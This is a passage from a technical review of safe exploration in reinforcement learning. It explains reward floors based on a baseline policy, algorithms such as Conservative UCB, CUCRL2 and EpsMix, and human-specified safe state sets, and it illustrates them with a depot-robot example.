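# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: reward floors set by a baseline policy and safe states set by a specification

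## What does it mean for a learning agent to explore safely?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. The method suits tasks where people can easily recognise success but would struggle to write down how to achieve it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives chess as an example.

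A reinforcement learning agent must try unfamiliar actions to improve, and some of them do harm. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping that harm within acceptable bounds while the agent learns. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) still call it one of the field's fundamental challenges and say that it limits the use of such agents in the real world. The difficulty lies partly in the algorithms and partly in the meaning of "safe". Some researchers call an agent safe if it never loses much reward while it learns, and others if it never leaves the states people have approved.

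### States, policies and value

A state, s, describes the agent's situation at one moment; for a helicopter it might contain position, speed and tilt. An action, a, is something the agent can do in that state. Each action produces a new state and a reward r(s, a), and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field.

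A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may involve chance, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect from a given starting state. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, use the textbook formula, which amounts to

V(π, s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

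Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the value. When every run begins in the same state, we can leave the state out of the notation and write V(π).

An agent that knew P and r could work out the best policy by calculation alone. A learning agent lacks that knowledge and has to gather experience. Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on present information, in order to find out what they lead to. It usually costs reward, and regret measures how much. Suppose that learning proceeds in episodes, separate runs that each begin afresh, and that the agent follows policy πₙ in episode n. If π⋆ is the best policy, the regret after N episodes is

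Regret(N) = Σₙ [V(π⋆) − V(πₙ)], summed over n = 1, …, N

If the best policy would average a reward of 10 per episode and an agent averages 8 over 100 episodes, the agent's regret is 200. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also uses regret, but defines π⋆ as the best policy among those that respect a safety limit. In both cases, the agent is compared with a policy that nobody has found yet. A baseline policy is a more modest standard, a known and working policy whose reward the operators can look up.

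Many exploration algorithms come with a proof that the agent will eventually do nearly as well as possible. These proofs tend to assume an ergodic environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes this as an environment where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". It also points out that most physical systems are not ergodic, because they would break before the agent had explored very much. A robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and a skier who follows a slope into a valley with no lift cannot get back up.

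The usual way to write harm into the model is to count it separately from reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 whenever the agent touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise, together with a limit d. If C(π) is the total cost that policy π can expect to run up, with the same discounting as for reward, the task becomes

maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

In *CRAX*, a set of simulated test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call this the most widely adopted formulation in the literature. Because C(π) is an average, a policy can satisfy a limit of 25 even if one run in 25 has a cost of 500, as long as the other runs have zero cost. But safe runs can't offset some harms. For example, Kushwaha and colleagues note that exceeding a robot arm's torque limit even once can damage the hardware irreversibly. They class such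 limits as instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every time step.

### Why exploration is dangerous outside a simulator

An agent using epsilon-greedy exploration usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. An agent using R-max treats every action it has not yet tried enough as though it gave the highest possible reward, which draws it towards whatever it knows least about. Neither rule accounts for danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) observes that this hardly matters in an Atari game, where the worst outcome is a lower score. Elsewhere, a badly chosen action can destroy the agent or leave it in a state with no way out. The paper's example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. More sophisticated exploration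 may even be worse, because an agent that pursues one bad plan coherently over many steps can do more damage than one that acts at random.

The common remedy is to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei credited simulators with most of the successes of reinforcement learning up to then, but doubted that the approach could be extended much further. For many problems no simulator exists, or none is accurate enough for the learned behaviour to succeed in the real environment. They thought interactions between people and AI systems were especially hard to simulate. Engineers can also hard-code a response to danger, such as making a robot helicopter override its policy and gain height when it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things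 can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but they argue that an agent running a power grid could probably fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

An agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. In a task such as hovering a helicopter, epsilon-greedy exploration may therefore cause repeated crashes. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that no agent can wholly avoid undesirable situations in a high-risk environment without some knowledge from outside its own experience. If they are right, every workable definition of safe exploration has to specify the source of that knowledge, such as a baseline policy or a human-written list of acceptable states.

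### The finished policy and the learning that produced it

The condition C(π) ≤ d applies to a single policy, but a learning agent goes through many policies during training, and testing the final one doesn't show what the earlier ones did. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers report the average cost per step over all of training, along with the cost of the final policy.

The difference is large in practice. In one task built by Tomilin and colleagues, a simulated humanoid has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and the total cost of an episode must stay below 25. They trained four algorithms designed for constrained problems for 500 million steps. All four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O exceeded it the most, by more than 25 on average across training. FOCOPS, the only one that stayed within the limit throughout,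 barely learned the task. On two navigation tasks, all four broke the limit noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the obstacle García and Fernández described, which is that the agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. These violations happened in simulation, but on a physical machine they would have been real, and a table of final results would have left them out.

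Wendl and colleagues accept poor reward during learning but require the safety limit to hold in every episode. That is surely right for a robot that might hit someone. It fits less well where people depend on the agent's output while it learns, because poor reward then harms them directly.

### Three definitions from 2011

The standard survey definition, from García and Fernández, allows both views. It describes safe reinforcement learning as learning in problems where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", which are two quite different requirements. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of safety in use: consistent performance, obedience to constraints, an objective that matches what people want, and openness to human intervention.

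The 2011 workshop paper *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, by Moldovan and Abbeel, proposed three definitions of safe exploration and matched each to a kind of application. It was a forerunner of their 2012 paper of the same name.

The most general of them requires that the agent always be able to return. It must stay within a connected part of the state space, where it can get from any state to any other, and its goal is assumed to lie in the same part. One example is a crawler robot that explores an earthquake site and must not get stuck in rubble. A simulated test used a terrain of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see only the heights of neighbouring squares. An explorer based on R-max went down into pits and stayed there. An explorer restricted to moves that it could eventually reverse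 mapped the whole connected area where it started. The 2012 paper develops this version into a formal definition.

Another definition requires the expected reward to stay above a user-specified minimum. It is meant for operators who already have a reasonably good policy and want a better one, but cannot take the system out of production while it learns. An example is adjusting a chemical plant's process parameters to reduce costs. Exploration is safe there if revenue stays high enough to cover expenses, so a valve setting can be unsafe only because of its effect on revenue.

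The remaining definition requires the agent to stay within a "user specified set of safe states". This is appropriate, the authors write, when the state space is simple enough for an expert to describe such a set. For a robot helicopter, for example, experienced pilots can give ranges for pitch, roll, yaw, position, velocity and angular velocity within which it would land safely if someone shut off the controls. Moldovan and Abbeel describe in the 2012 paper how human learners do much the same. A novice with a radio-controlled helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough that it would still land safely if shut down. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute a similar definition to Hans and colleagues, in which humans label states as safe or unsafe and a safe agent never reaches an unsafe state.

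In all three of the 2011 definitions, the user chooses the probability with which the guarantee must hold, since nobody can rule out every accident. If no policy reaches that probability, the agent gives up exploring and makes itself as safe as it can. The definitions cover different subject matter but fit a single mathematical formula.

The comparison below is between reward floors and safe sets. A reward floor is the least reward that an exploring agent may collect, usually a fraction 1 − α of the baseline policy's reward. With α = 0.1, the floor is 90% of the baseline's reward. An intent specification is an explicit human statement, separate from the reward, of which states are acceptable, and the safe set consists of the states it permits. The phrase "intent specification" is rare in the literature. Researchers usually write "safety specification", as Ray and colleagues do, or refer to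 a user-specified safe set.

### A depot robot with four routes

Suppose a robot carries goods across a depot and chooses one of four routes for each run. Its operators have listed the areas it may enter, and the list does not include a staff-only area.

| Route | Pay per run | Areas crossed |
|---|---|---|
| A (the baseline) | 10 | Permitted areas only |
| B | 14 | Always crosses the staff-only area |
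| C | 12 on 99% of runs, 0 on the other 1% (mean 11.88) | Permitted areas on 99% of runs; crosses the staff-only area on the 1% that pay 0 |
| D | Somewhere between 0 and 15 | Permitted areas only |

The figures for routes A, B and C come from records of past runs. Nobody has yet sent the robot along route D, and the operators know only the two bounds on its reward. Each run is an episode with a single decision, so the value of a route is its average reward. The baseline policy always takes route A.

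## How can an agent explore while its total reward stays close to the baseline's?

The depot robot's problem is a multi-armed bandit, the simplest setting in which an agent has to explore. In each round the agent chooses one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average depends only on that arm. The choice doesn't affect later rounds. Researchers first worked out how to explore above a reward floor for bandits, and the methods for full Markov decision processes use the same idea. The agent builds up reward above the floor by following the baseline, then risks that surplus on experiments.

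### Saving up for an experiment

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a fictional company that wants to try new content on its website. The manager suspects that some alternative would earn more, but the company cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. An ordinary bandit algorithm experiments most at the start, when it knows least, so it could break that limit almost immediately.

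Let μ₀ be the average reward of the baseline arm and μ(aₛ) the average reward of the arm that the agent plays in round s. The condition is

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀ for every round t

The budget is the left side minus the right. Each round of playing the baseline adds μ₀ to the left side and (1 − α)μ₀ to the right, so the budget grows by αμ₀. Playing any arm that averages less than (1 − α)μ₀ shrinks it.

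For the depot robot with α = 0.1, the floor is 9 per run, and each run of route A adds 1 to the budget. Route D might give no reward, and then one run of it would use up 9 of the budget.

| Runs so far | Total reward if D pays 0 | Floor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 of A, then 1 of D | 80 | 81 | −1 |
| 9 of A, then 1 of D | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The robot must therefore run A nine times before it can try D once. In general, an agent that must allow for a reward of zero needs (1 − α)/α baseline rounds for each experiment, or 19 when α = 0.05 and 4 when α = 0.2. It needs fewer if the experiment is known to yield some minimum reward above zero. If the operators could show that D always yields at least 4, five runs of A would be enough, because 50 + 4 = 6 × 9.

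Rewards are usually random, so one run of D would reveal little about its average. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, keeps a confidence interval for each arm, a range that very probably contains the arm's true average. The agent favours the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, or upper confidence bound (UCB), since that arm might be the best. Before playing it, the agent recalculates the budget as though every arm except the baseline were only as good as the lower end of its interval. If the budget would still be at least zero, the agent plays the favoured arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline. More trials narrow an arm's interval, and once the lower end for a good arm rises above the floor, playing that arm adds to the budget.

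Wu and colleagues note that an agent could build its surplus by falling back on whichever arm has the highest guaranteed average, instead of on the baseline. Two runs of route B would build enough surplus for one run of D, since 28 ≥ 27. This calculation does not account for B crossing the staff-only area.

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) splits the procedure into two steps, choosing the most promising arm and then testing it. The weakness of this order is that if the arm fails the test, the agent returns to the baseline even when another unfamiliar arm would have passed. Azize and Gaizi (2021), in *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, reverse the order in one of their algorithms, so the agent first finds every option that passes and then picks the most promising of those.

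They also propose applying the floor only at regular checkpoints. With a checkpoint every ten runs, the depot robot could try D first and make up the loss with nine runs of A. Wu and colleagues had compared their method with an algorithm that has to meet the floor only in the final round. This looser requirement does not improve the best possible worst-case guarantee, but it gave the algorithm a significant advantage in their simulations because it could explore early. Operators can allow this only if they could survive the early losses.

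The condition also applies to expected reward, so an agent can satisfy it and still collect less than the floor through bad luck. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the floor to the rewards the agent actually receives. They assume that the baseline arm gives a known, constant reward, so each baseline round adds a known amount to the agent's margin above the floor.

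In online advertising, the best advertisement depends on the visitor, and the baseline's expected reward changes from round to round. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) describe each action by a list of features and assume that its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The agent learns the weights, so showing one advertisement teaches it something about the others. Their algorithm, CLUCB, runs the budget test with the least favourable weights that still fit the data. They simulated 100 actions with four features each, used the tenth-best action as the baseline, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. CLUCB followed the baseline at first, for longer when α was small, and then performed almost as well as the unconstrained algorithm. CLUCB was never below the floor during the first 1,000 rounds, whereas the unconstrained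 algorithm was below it in a significant number of them.

### How much saving is enough?

The simplest strategy is to play the baseline until the budget could cover any later loss, and then to explore without restriction. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. They calculate that its regret is high, because the agent must first build up a budget that covers the worst regret it might incur over the whole period, and a longer period requires a larger budget. The floor therefore multiplies the regret under BudgetFirst, whereas it only adds a term under Conservative UCB.

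Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, found that this calculation had greatly overstated the saving required. Let Δ₀ be the gap between the best arm's average reward and the baseline's. The floor then lies Δ₀ + αμ₀ below the best arm. Suppose that an unconstrained algorithm has a regret of at most C√n after n exploratory rounds, where C depends on the problem. Its total shortfall below the floor is at most

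C√n − (Δ₀ + αμ₀) · n

The first term grows more slowly than the second, so the shortfall reaches a peak and then declines. The peak is C² / 4(Δ₀ + αμ₀). Each baseline round saves αμ₀, so the number of baseline rounds that will cover the peak is

C² / [4αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)]

This expression does not depend on the total number of rounds. For the depot robot, suppose that C = 30 and that route B is the best, so Δ₀ = 4. The shortfall peaks at 45, after nine exploratory runs, and 45 runs of route A make up for it whether the robot makes a thousand runs or a million. Halving α to 0.05 raises the number of route A runs needed to 100.

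With its savings set at this level, the save-first strategy has the lowest possible worst-case regret, up to constant and logarithmic factors. But the agent must know Δ₀, and operators seldom know how much better the best option is than the baseline. Yang and colleagues show that an agent can match this regret without knowing Δ₀, again up to constant and logarithmic factors, by checking its budget as it goes.

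Kazerouni and colleagues had already proved that CLUCB plays the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. The corresponding limit for Conservative UCB contains a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. Du and colleagues, who place their floor on the rewards received, also obtain an extra regret that does not depend on the length of the run.

### What changes when actions have lasting effects

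In a bandit with a fixed baseline arm, each round of the baseline adds the same amount to the budget. This is not true in a Markov decision process, where actions change the state. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) gave the first analysis of the problem in that setting, in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that an action can look safe for one step and still lead to a part of the environment where the agent cannot stay above the floor. Returning to the baseline policy may not help straight away, because the agent is somewhere the baseline would not have taken it.

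Suppose route D ends at a distant dock, and the next run along route A, starting from there, earns a reward of only 6. The floor still rises by 9, because the robot is compared with one that has used route A all along. This baseline run therefore lowers the budget by 3. The robot must now build up a budget of 12 before it tries D, 9 for the D run and 3 for the A run that follows. This takes twelve runs of A instead of nine.

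The agent also has to look further ahead than in a bandit problem, where it can judge an arm one round at a time. A policy's benefits may take many steps to appear, so the agent has to predict its total reward over all of them in an environment it does not yet understand.

### Four ways to write the floor

Garcelon and colleagues consider four versions of the condition. All four require the agent's total at every step t to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total, but each version uses a different quantity as the total.

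The most direct way to adapt the bandit approach is to replace an arm's average reward with a policy's gain, which is the average reward per step the policy would earn if it ran forever. This can misstate the agent's total reward because a policy's early rewards can be far from its gain. For example, a policy that earns nothing for 100 steps and 12 per step from then on has a gain of 12. An agent that ran it for only the first 50 steps would be credited with 600 but would have earned nothing.

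Using the rewards that the agent actually receives would remove this problem, and Garcelon and colleagues agree that such a guarantee would be desirable in principle. But it is impossible to keep, because even an agent that followed the best policy from the first step could fall below the floor through an unlucky run of rewards and transitions. Allowing for luck would mean permitting a shortfall that grows in proportion to √t. Du and colleagues avoid the difficulty only because their baseline gives a fixed reward and their problem has no changing states.

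Another possibility is to compare the expected total rewards of the agent and the baseline. The agent's expected total is an average over every way its learning might have gone, including policies it would have chosen if early rewards had been different. The agent goes through only one course of learning, so it cannot estimate this average from its own experience. It could simulate its learning many times in a model of the environment, but this would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and the model's errors would add up as t grew.

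The version they adopt takes the sequence of policies that the agent has actually played, μₜ = (π₁, …, πₜ), and treats it as though someone had fixed it in advance. With π₀ as the baseline policy and s as the starting state, the condition is

E[r₁ + … + rₜ | s, μₜ] ≥ (1 − α) · E[r₁ + … + rₜ | s, π₀] for every step t

The average here covers the randomness of the environment but not the other policies the agent might have chosen. Bad luck with rewards therefore doesn't count as a violation, but early losses do, and the agent can check the condition with its own data. The sequence μₜ still depends on chance, so the guarantee is that the condition holds at all times with high probability.

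This wording protects the operators from an agent that chooses bad policies, but not from a sequence of good choices that happens to turn out badly. A business with very little cash might care more about the second risk.

When every episode has a fixed length and begins in the same state, the condition becomes much simpler:

V(π₁) + … + V(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V(π₀) for every episode k

This is the bandit condition with whole policies in place of arms. Because the environment restarts after each episode, an experiment in one episode can't reduce the rewards the baseline would earn in later ones.

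### CUCRL2 step by step

For environments that never restart, Garcelon and colleagues propose CUCRL2. It adds a budget test to UCRL2, an established exploration algorithm. The agent works in stretches of varying length and follows a single policy throughout each one. (The paper calls them episodes, but the environment does not reset between them.)

Before the agent can test a policy, it has to use the policy's gain to predict its total reward over a limited number of steps. If a policy has gain g, its expected total over t steps lies between t·g − b and t·g + b, where b, the span of the bias, measures how much difference the starting state can make. At the start of each stretch, the agent does the following.

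1. It uses its records of past actions to work out a range of plausible values for every average reward and every transition probability. Together, these ranges define a set of plausible environments, which contains the real one with high probability.
2. It searches this set for the policy and environment that give the highest gain. This is the optimistic policy, the one that would be best if everything uncertain turned out well.
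3. It evaluates the same policy pessimistically, by finding the lowest gain, g⁻, that the policy could have in any plausible environment, and the allowance b⁻ that goes with it.
4. It tests the budget. Let Tⱼ be the length of stretch j, and let g₀ and b₀ be the baseline's gain and allowance. Leaving out small numerical tolerances, the test is

   Σⱼ (Tⱼ · gⱼ⁻ − bⱼ⁻) ≥ (1 − α) · (t · g₀ + b₀)

The sum covers all past stretches and the proposed one, and t is their combined length. For stretches in which the agent followed the baseline, the sum uses the baseline's figures.
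5. If the proposed policy passes, the agent follows it for the whole stretch. If not, the agent follows the baseline.

The agent does not know in advance how long a stretch will last. A stretch ends when the agent has roughly doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state, or when the stretch is one step longer than the previous one, whichever comes first. If the proposed policy might earn less than the floor, the test uses the maximum length.

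The test is conservative because it compares a low estimate of the agent's total reward with a high estimate of the baseline's. The agent also keeps learning while it follows the baseline, since it adds those observations to its model. The basic form of CLUCB instead discards such observations, mainly to keep the mathematics simple.

### The assumptions and the cost

CUCRL2 requires a finite number of states and actions, and it needs to know the baseline's gain and bias. Garcelon and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that the gain and bias are known, since a company will have historical data on the policy it already uses. If they aren't known, the agent can estimate them, using a high estimate for the floor and a low one for the times it followed the baseline itself. Garcelon and colleagues admit that this is very pessimistic.

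The environment must also be ergodic in a stronger sense than usual, meaning that every policy must eventually reach every state. This excludes any environment where the agent could get stuck. UCRL2 needs only the usual kind of ergodicity because it makes only optimistic estimates. CUCRL2 also needs a lower bound on what each past policy earned, and that bound depends on the longest time any policy might take to get from one state to another, which can be far longer than the quickest route.

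Under these assumptions, the regret of CUCRL2 after T steps grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. UCRL2 has the same rate. However, CUCRL2 may follow the baseline for a number of steps that also grows in proportion to √T, whereas the best bandit algorithms need only a constant number.

The difference comes from the states. Each stretch begins wherever the last one ended, so the agent must deduct an allowance b⁻ for each one, and the number of stretches can grow like √T. Random transitions add an uncertainty of the same order. A bandit has only one state, so it avoids both the deductions and this added uncertainty. When episodes restart from a known state, most of the difficulty goes away, and Garcelon and colleagues prove that the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. They leave open whether the stronger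 assumption and the dependence on the slowest policy are unavoidable when the environment never restarts.

### Keeping a shop in stock

Their main experiment is a simulated inventory problem. Each month, a manager with room for six items decides how many to order before learning that month's demand. Orders and storage cost money, and sales earn money. The baseline is a simple reordering rule with a target stock of four items. On a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, its gain is 0.565, about 94% of the best policy's 0.603.

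With α = 0.1, for example, the floor rises by about 0.509 per step, and each baseline step adds 0.0565 to the agent's margin above it. To run an untested policy for 100 steps while having to assume that it would receive no reward, the agent would first need about 900 baseline steps, plus a few more to cover the allowances for starting states.

Garcelon and colleagues ran UCRL2 and CUCRL2 for 70,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 runs. CUCRL2 began by following the baseline, so its regret grew at the baseline's rate. Once it had built up a margin, it alternated between exploratory policies and the baseline, and eventually behaved like UCRL2. A larger α shortened the first phase. UCRL2 converged faster, but during the first 15,000 steps it was below the floor a significant part of the time, especially when α was small. CUCRL2 never fell below the floor for any α they tried. In these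 tests, the agent re-evaluated its past policies with its latest data at every stretch. This gives a better estimate of the budget, but the regret proof does not cover this re-evaluation.

Azize and Gaizi repeated the inventory test for 10,000 steps with α = 0.1 and found CUCRL2 only slightly slower than UCRL2. They also tested a learner that adjusts a policy's parameters directly, without building a model of the environment. They used linear policies, which suit this problem badly because the best policy is a threshold rule. Without a floor, the learner did worse than the baseline and never recovered, but with one it stayed close to the baseline's performance. This may be the best practical argument for a reward floor, since operators can't be sure in advance that their learning algorithm suits the task.

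In a harder test, Garcelon and colleagues had the agent maintain a machine with several components, modelled with 121 states and four actions. They set α = 0.001, so the agent could give up only a thousandth of the baseline's reward. UCRL2 was below the floor for 53% of the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 never fell below the floor. The baseline in this test took a random action 30% of the time, which must have helped, because CUCRL2 could learn about alternatives while following the baseline. In a small grid world with restarts and α = 0.05, an unconstrained algorithm was below the floor in 83% of the first 300 episodes.

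All these environments are small simulations in which the experimenters could calculate the baseline's true value. The results confirm that the budget test works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how well it would work with an inaccurate estimate of that value.

### The least that a floor can cost

A regret guarantee shows that an algorithm learns at least a certain amount, but not whether a better algorithm could learn more. Answering that question requires a lower bound, a proof that every algorithm has at least a certain regret in some environment. Wu and colleagues proved one for ordinary bandits, and Yang and colleagues proved the first lower bounds for linear bandits and for Markov decision processes with a floor.

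Their proof turns the calculation of the peak shortfall around. In some environment, any algorithm must suffer a regret of at least a constant times √n while it explores, so its shortfall must reach a certain height. Only baseline play, at αV(π₀) per episode, can cover it. An agent that plays the baseline less often than this breaks the floor, and one that plays it often enough loses Δ₀ each time. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret must be at least of the order of the larger of

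√(H³SAT) and H³SAΔ₀ / [αV(π₀) · (αV(π₀) + Δ₀)]

where Δ₀ is now V(π⋆) − V(π₀). The first quantity is the price of learning without any floor, and the second is the price of the floor. The second does not grow with T, so over a long enough period the floor costs almost nothing in comparison. It is zero if the baseline is already optimal, and it rises steeply as α shrinks.

The lower bound for linear bandits matched what CLUCB already achieved. For episodic problems, the guarantee that Garcelon and colleagues had proved contained H⁵S² where the lower bound has H³S, which is a factor of 1,200 in a grid with 12 cells and 10-step episodes. Yang and colleagues closed this gap, apart from constants and logarithms, with a sharper analysis and an algorithm that uses the same kind of budget test. Their results all concern problems that restart, so they don't settle the questions about CUCRL2.

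### Other kinds of allowance

Recent work applies the running budget to new kinds of feedback. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers agents that offer two items at a time and learn only which one the user prefers. It measures safety by dividing the total value of the better item in each pair by the baseline's total. In one experiment, an unconstrained learner started at a ratio of 0.862 and stayed below the required level for about 190 rounds. The version with a floor never dropped below 1.014, but its regret was 2.69 times as high. For another pair of algorithms, the floor raised regret by a factor of 1.39. Both constrained learners still did far better than an agent that never explored and always offered the baseline item.

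Sometimes the agent cannot return to the baseline to build up more room for losses. In *SHPRR* (2026), the agent may only try the alternatives, and the operators fix the permitted loss in advance. The agent's actual total reward may never fall short of the baseline's average total by more than that amount. The agent can still make up losses by playing an alternative that yields more reward than the baseline. An agent with one such alternative could keep sampling forever, so the paper also limits the number of trials.

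A percentage limit also lets the total loss grow in proportion to the number of runs. With α = 0.1, the depot robot can be 1,000 behind what route A would have earned after 1,000 runs, and a million behind after a million runs. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the expected loss against the baseline to an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This limit is much stricter over long periods, because the logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

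Neither kind of allowance restricts when the losses happen. After 900 runs of route A, the depot robot has a budget of 900, so it could then make 100 runs in a row with no reward. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the floor to hold in every episode, so extra reward in one episode can't offset a shortfall in another.

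## What changes if the reward floor must hold in every episode or before deployment?

When the floor applies to every episode, reward from earlier episodes no longer counts towards it. The condition that Li and colleagues set is

V(πₖ) ≥ F for every episode k, with probability at least 1 − δ

where πₖ is the policy in episode k, F is the floor and δ is a small risk that the operators accept. F can be any amount below the baseline's value, such as (1 − α)V(π₀). The condition suits tasks where each episode matters by itself. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not damage itself in any of its attempts to walk.

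The depot robot can no longer save up for an experiment, but it can still use the gap between the baseline and the floor by choosing its route at random. If it takes route D with probability p, and D might pay nothing, its expected reward is at least 10(1 − p). A floor of 9 then requires

10(1 − p) ≥ 9, so p ≤ 0.1

The robot may do this from its first run. Over a thousand runs it would take D about 100 times, which is as often as the running total would allow if D earned no reward. But the running total would allow all 100 of those runs to come in a row, while under the episode floor the chance that three given consecutive runs all use D is one in a thousand.

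The permitted probability rises as the robot learns. If its results show that D averages at least L, the limit becomes 1/(10 − L), which is 1/6 for L = 4 and 1/2 for L = 8. Once L reaches 9, the robot may take D every time.

The floor applies to the expected reward before the robot makes its random choice. If the robot picks D, that run may still earn no reward. If operators also wanted the floor to hold after the choice, they would have to rule out D permanently, because the robot could never gather the evidence that would raise L.

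### Mixing the baseline with an exploratory policy

Li and colleagues propose two algorithms. One of them, EpsMix, computes an optimistic policy, as CUCRL2 does, and then calculates lower bounds on the values of that policy and the baseline. If the optimistic policy's lower bound is above the floor, the agent follows that policy. If only the baseline's lower bound is above the floor, the agent picks one of the two policies at random, once at the start of the episode, with probabilities that make the weighted average of the two lower bounds equal to the floor.

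If neither bound reaches the floor, the agent follows the baseline. This happens early on because the algorithm has to estimate the baseline's value from experience. The depot robot can skip this phase only because its operators already know that route A averages 10.

StepMix makes its random choice within the episode. It considers policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and the optimistic policy after that. Here are some invented figures for an episode of three steps with a floor of 9:

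| Steps on the baseline before switching | Lower bound on value |
|---|---|
| 3 (never switches) | 9.8 |
| 2 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 8.6 |
| 0 | 5.0 |

The earliest switch that clears the floor comes after two steps. Switching after one step would fall short, but the agent can mix the two policies. They differ only in what they do at step 2, so the value of the mixture lies on a straight line between their values. The agent can give the bolder policy a probability of

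(9.4 − 9) / (9.4 − 8.6) = 0.5

It therefore follows the baseline at step 1, chooses between the baseline's action and the optimistic one with equal probability at step 2, and follows the optimistic policy at step 3. When an episode has only one decision, as in the depot, StepMix and EpsMix are the same.

Both algorithms stop needing the baseline after a limited number of episodes. Apart from constants and logarithms, their regret over T episodes grows like √(H³SAT), as it would without a floor. The floor adds a term that does not grow with T, of the order of

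H³SAΔ₀ · (1/κ² + S/κ)

where κ is the gap between the baseline's value and the floor. The lower bound that Yang and colleagues proved for running totals also applies here, since the episode floor is stricter. Li and colleagues say that their term matches it up to a constant. However, even without the S/κ part, their term is larger by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/κ. For the depot robot, if route B is the best, this factor is 5 when α = 0.1 and 41 when α = 0.01, so the match is much looser for a tight floor.

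The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions and a fixed starting state. The experiments used small random environments with five states, five actions and three-step episodes. StepMix and EpsMix never broke the floor there, while an unconstrained algorithm broke it in early episodes. Li and colleagues also tested two algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes in an even smaller environment. One stopped following the baseline sooner than StepMix and EpsMix but had much higher regret, and the other never stopped following it.

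If the operators have only a record of an unknown policy's behaviour, the agent can first learn a baseline from that record. The number of recorded episodes it needs is proportional to 1/κ², so halving the gap between the recorded policy and the floor quadruples the data required.

### Testing a policy on old data

Safe policy improvement goes further and applies the floor before deployment. An algorithm receives a fixed record of past decisions and may propose a new policy only if the record shows, with high confidence, that the policy will do at least about as well as the baseline. Simão (2023) explains in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* that stakeholders are unlikely to switch to a learned policy that might cause a considerable loss. Mistakes can also last a long time. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*,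 mention crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may not be clear for several years.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose the floor F and the risk δ, and require that

Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with V(π) < F) ≤ δ

To estimate how a new policy would have done, they reweight the recorded episodes. The total reward of each episode is multiplied by

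[π(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / π₀(a₂ | s₂)] × …

with one factor for each step. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often than the baseline count for more. This technique is importance sampling.

Suppose, for this example only, that the depot's old policy took route A on 90% of runs and D on 10%. To judge a policy that always takes D, the algorithm multiplies the reward of each D run by 10 and ignores every A run, so only about ten in 100 records are useful. If an episode contained five such choices, only about one episode in 100,000 would be useful, and its reward would be multiplied by 100,000. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with episode length.

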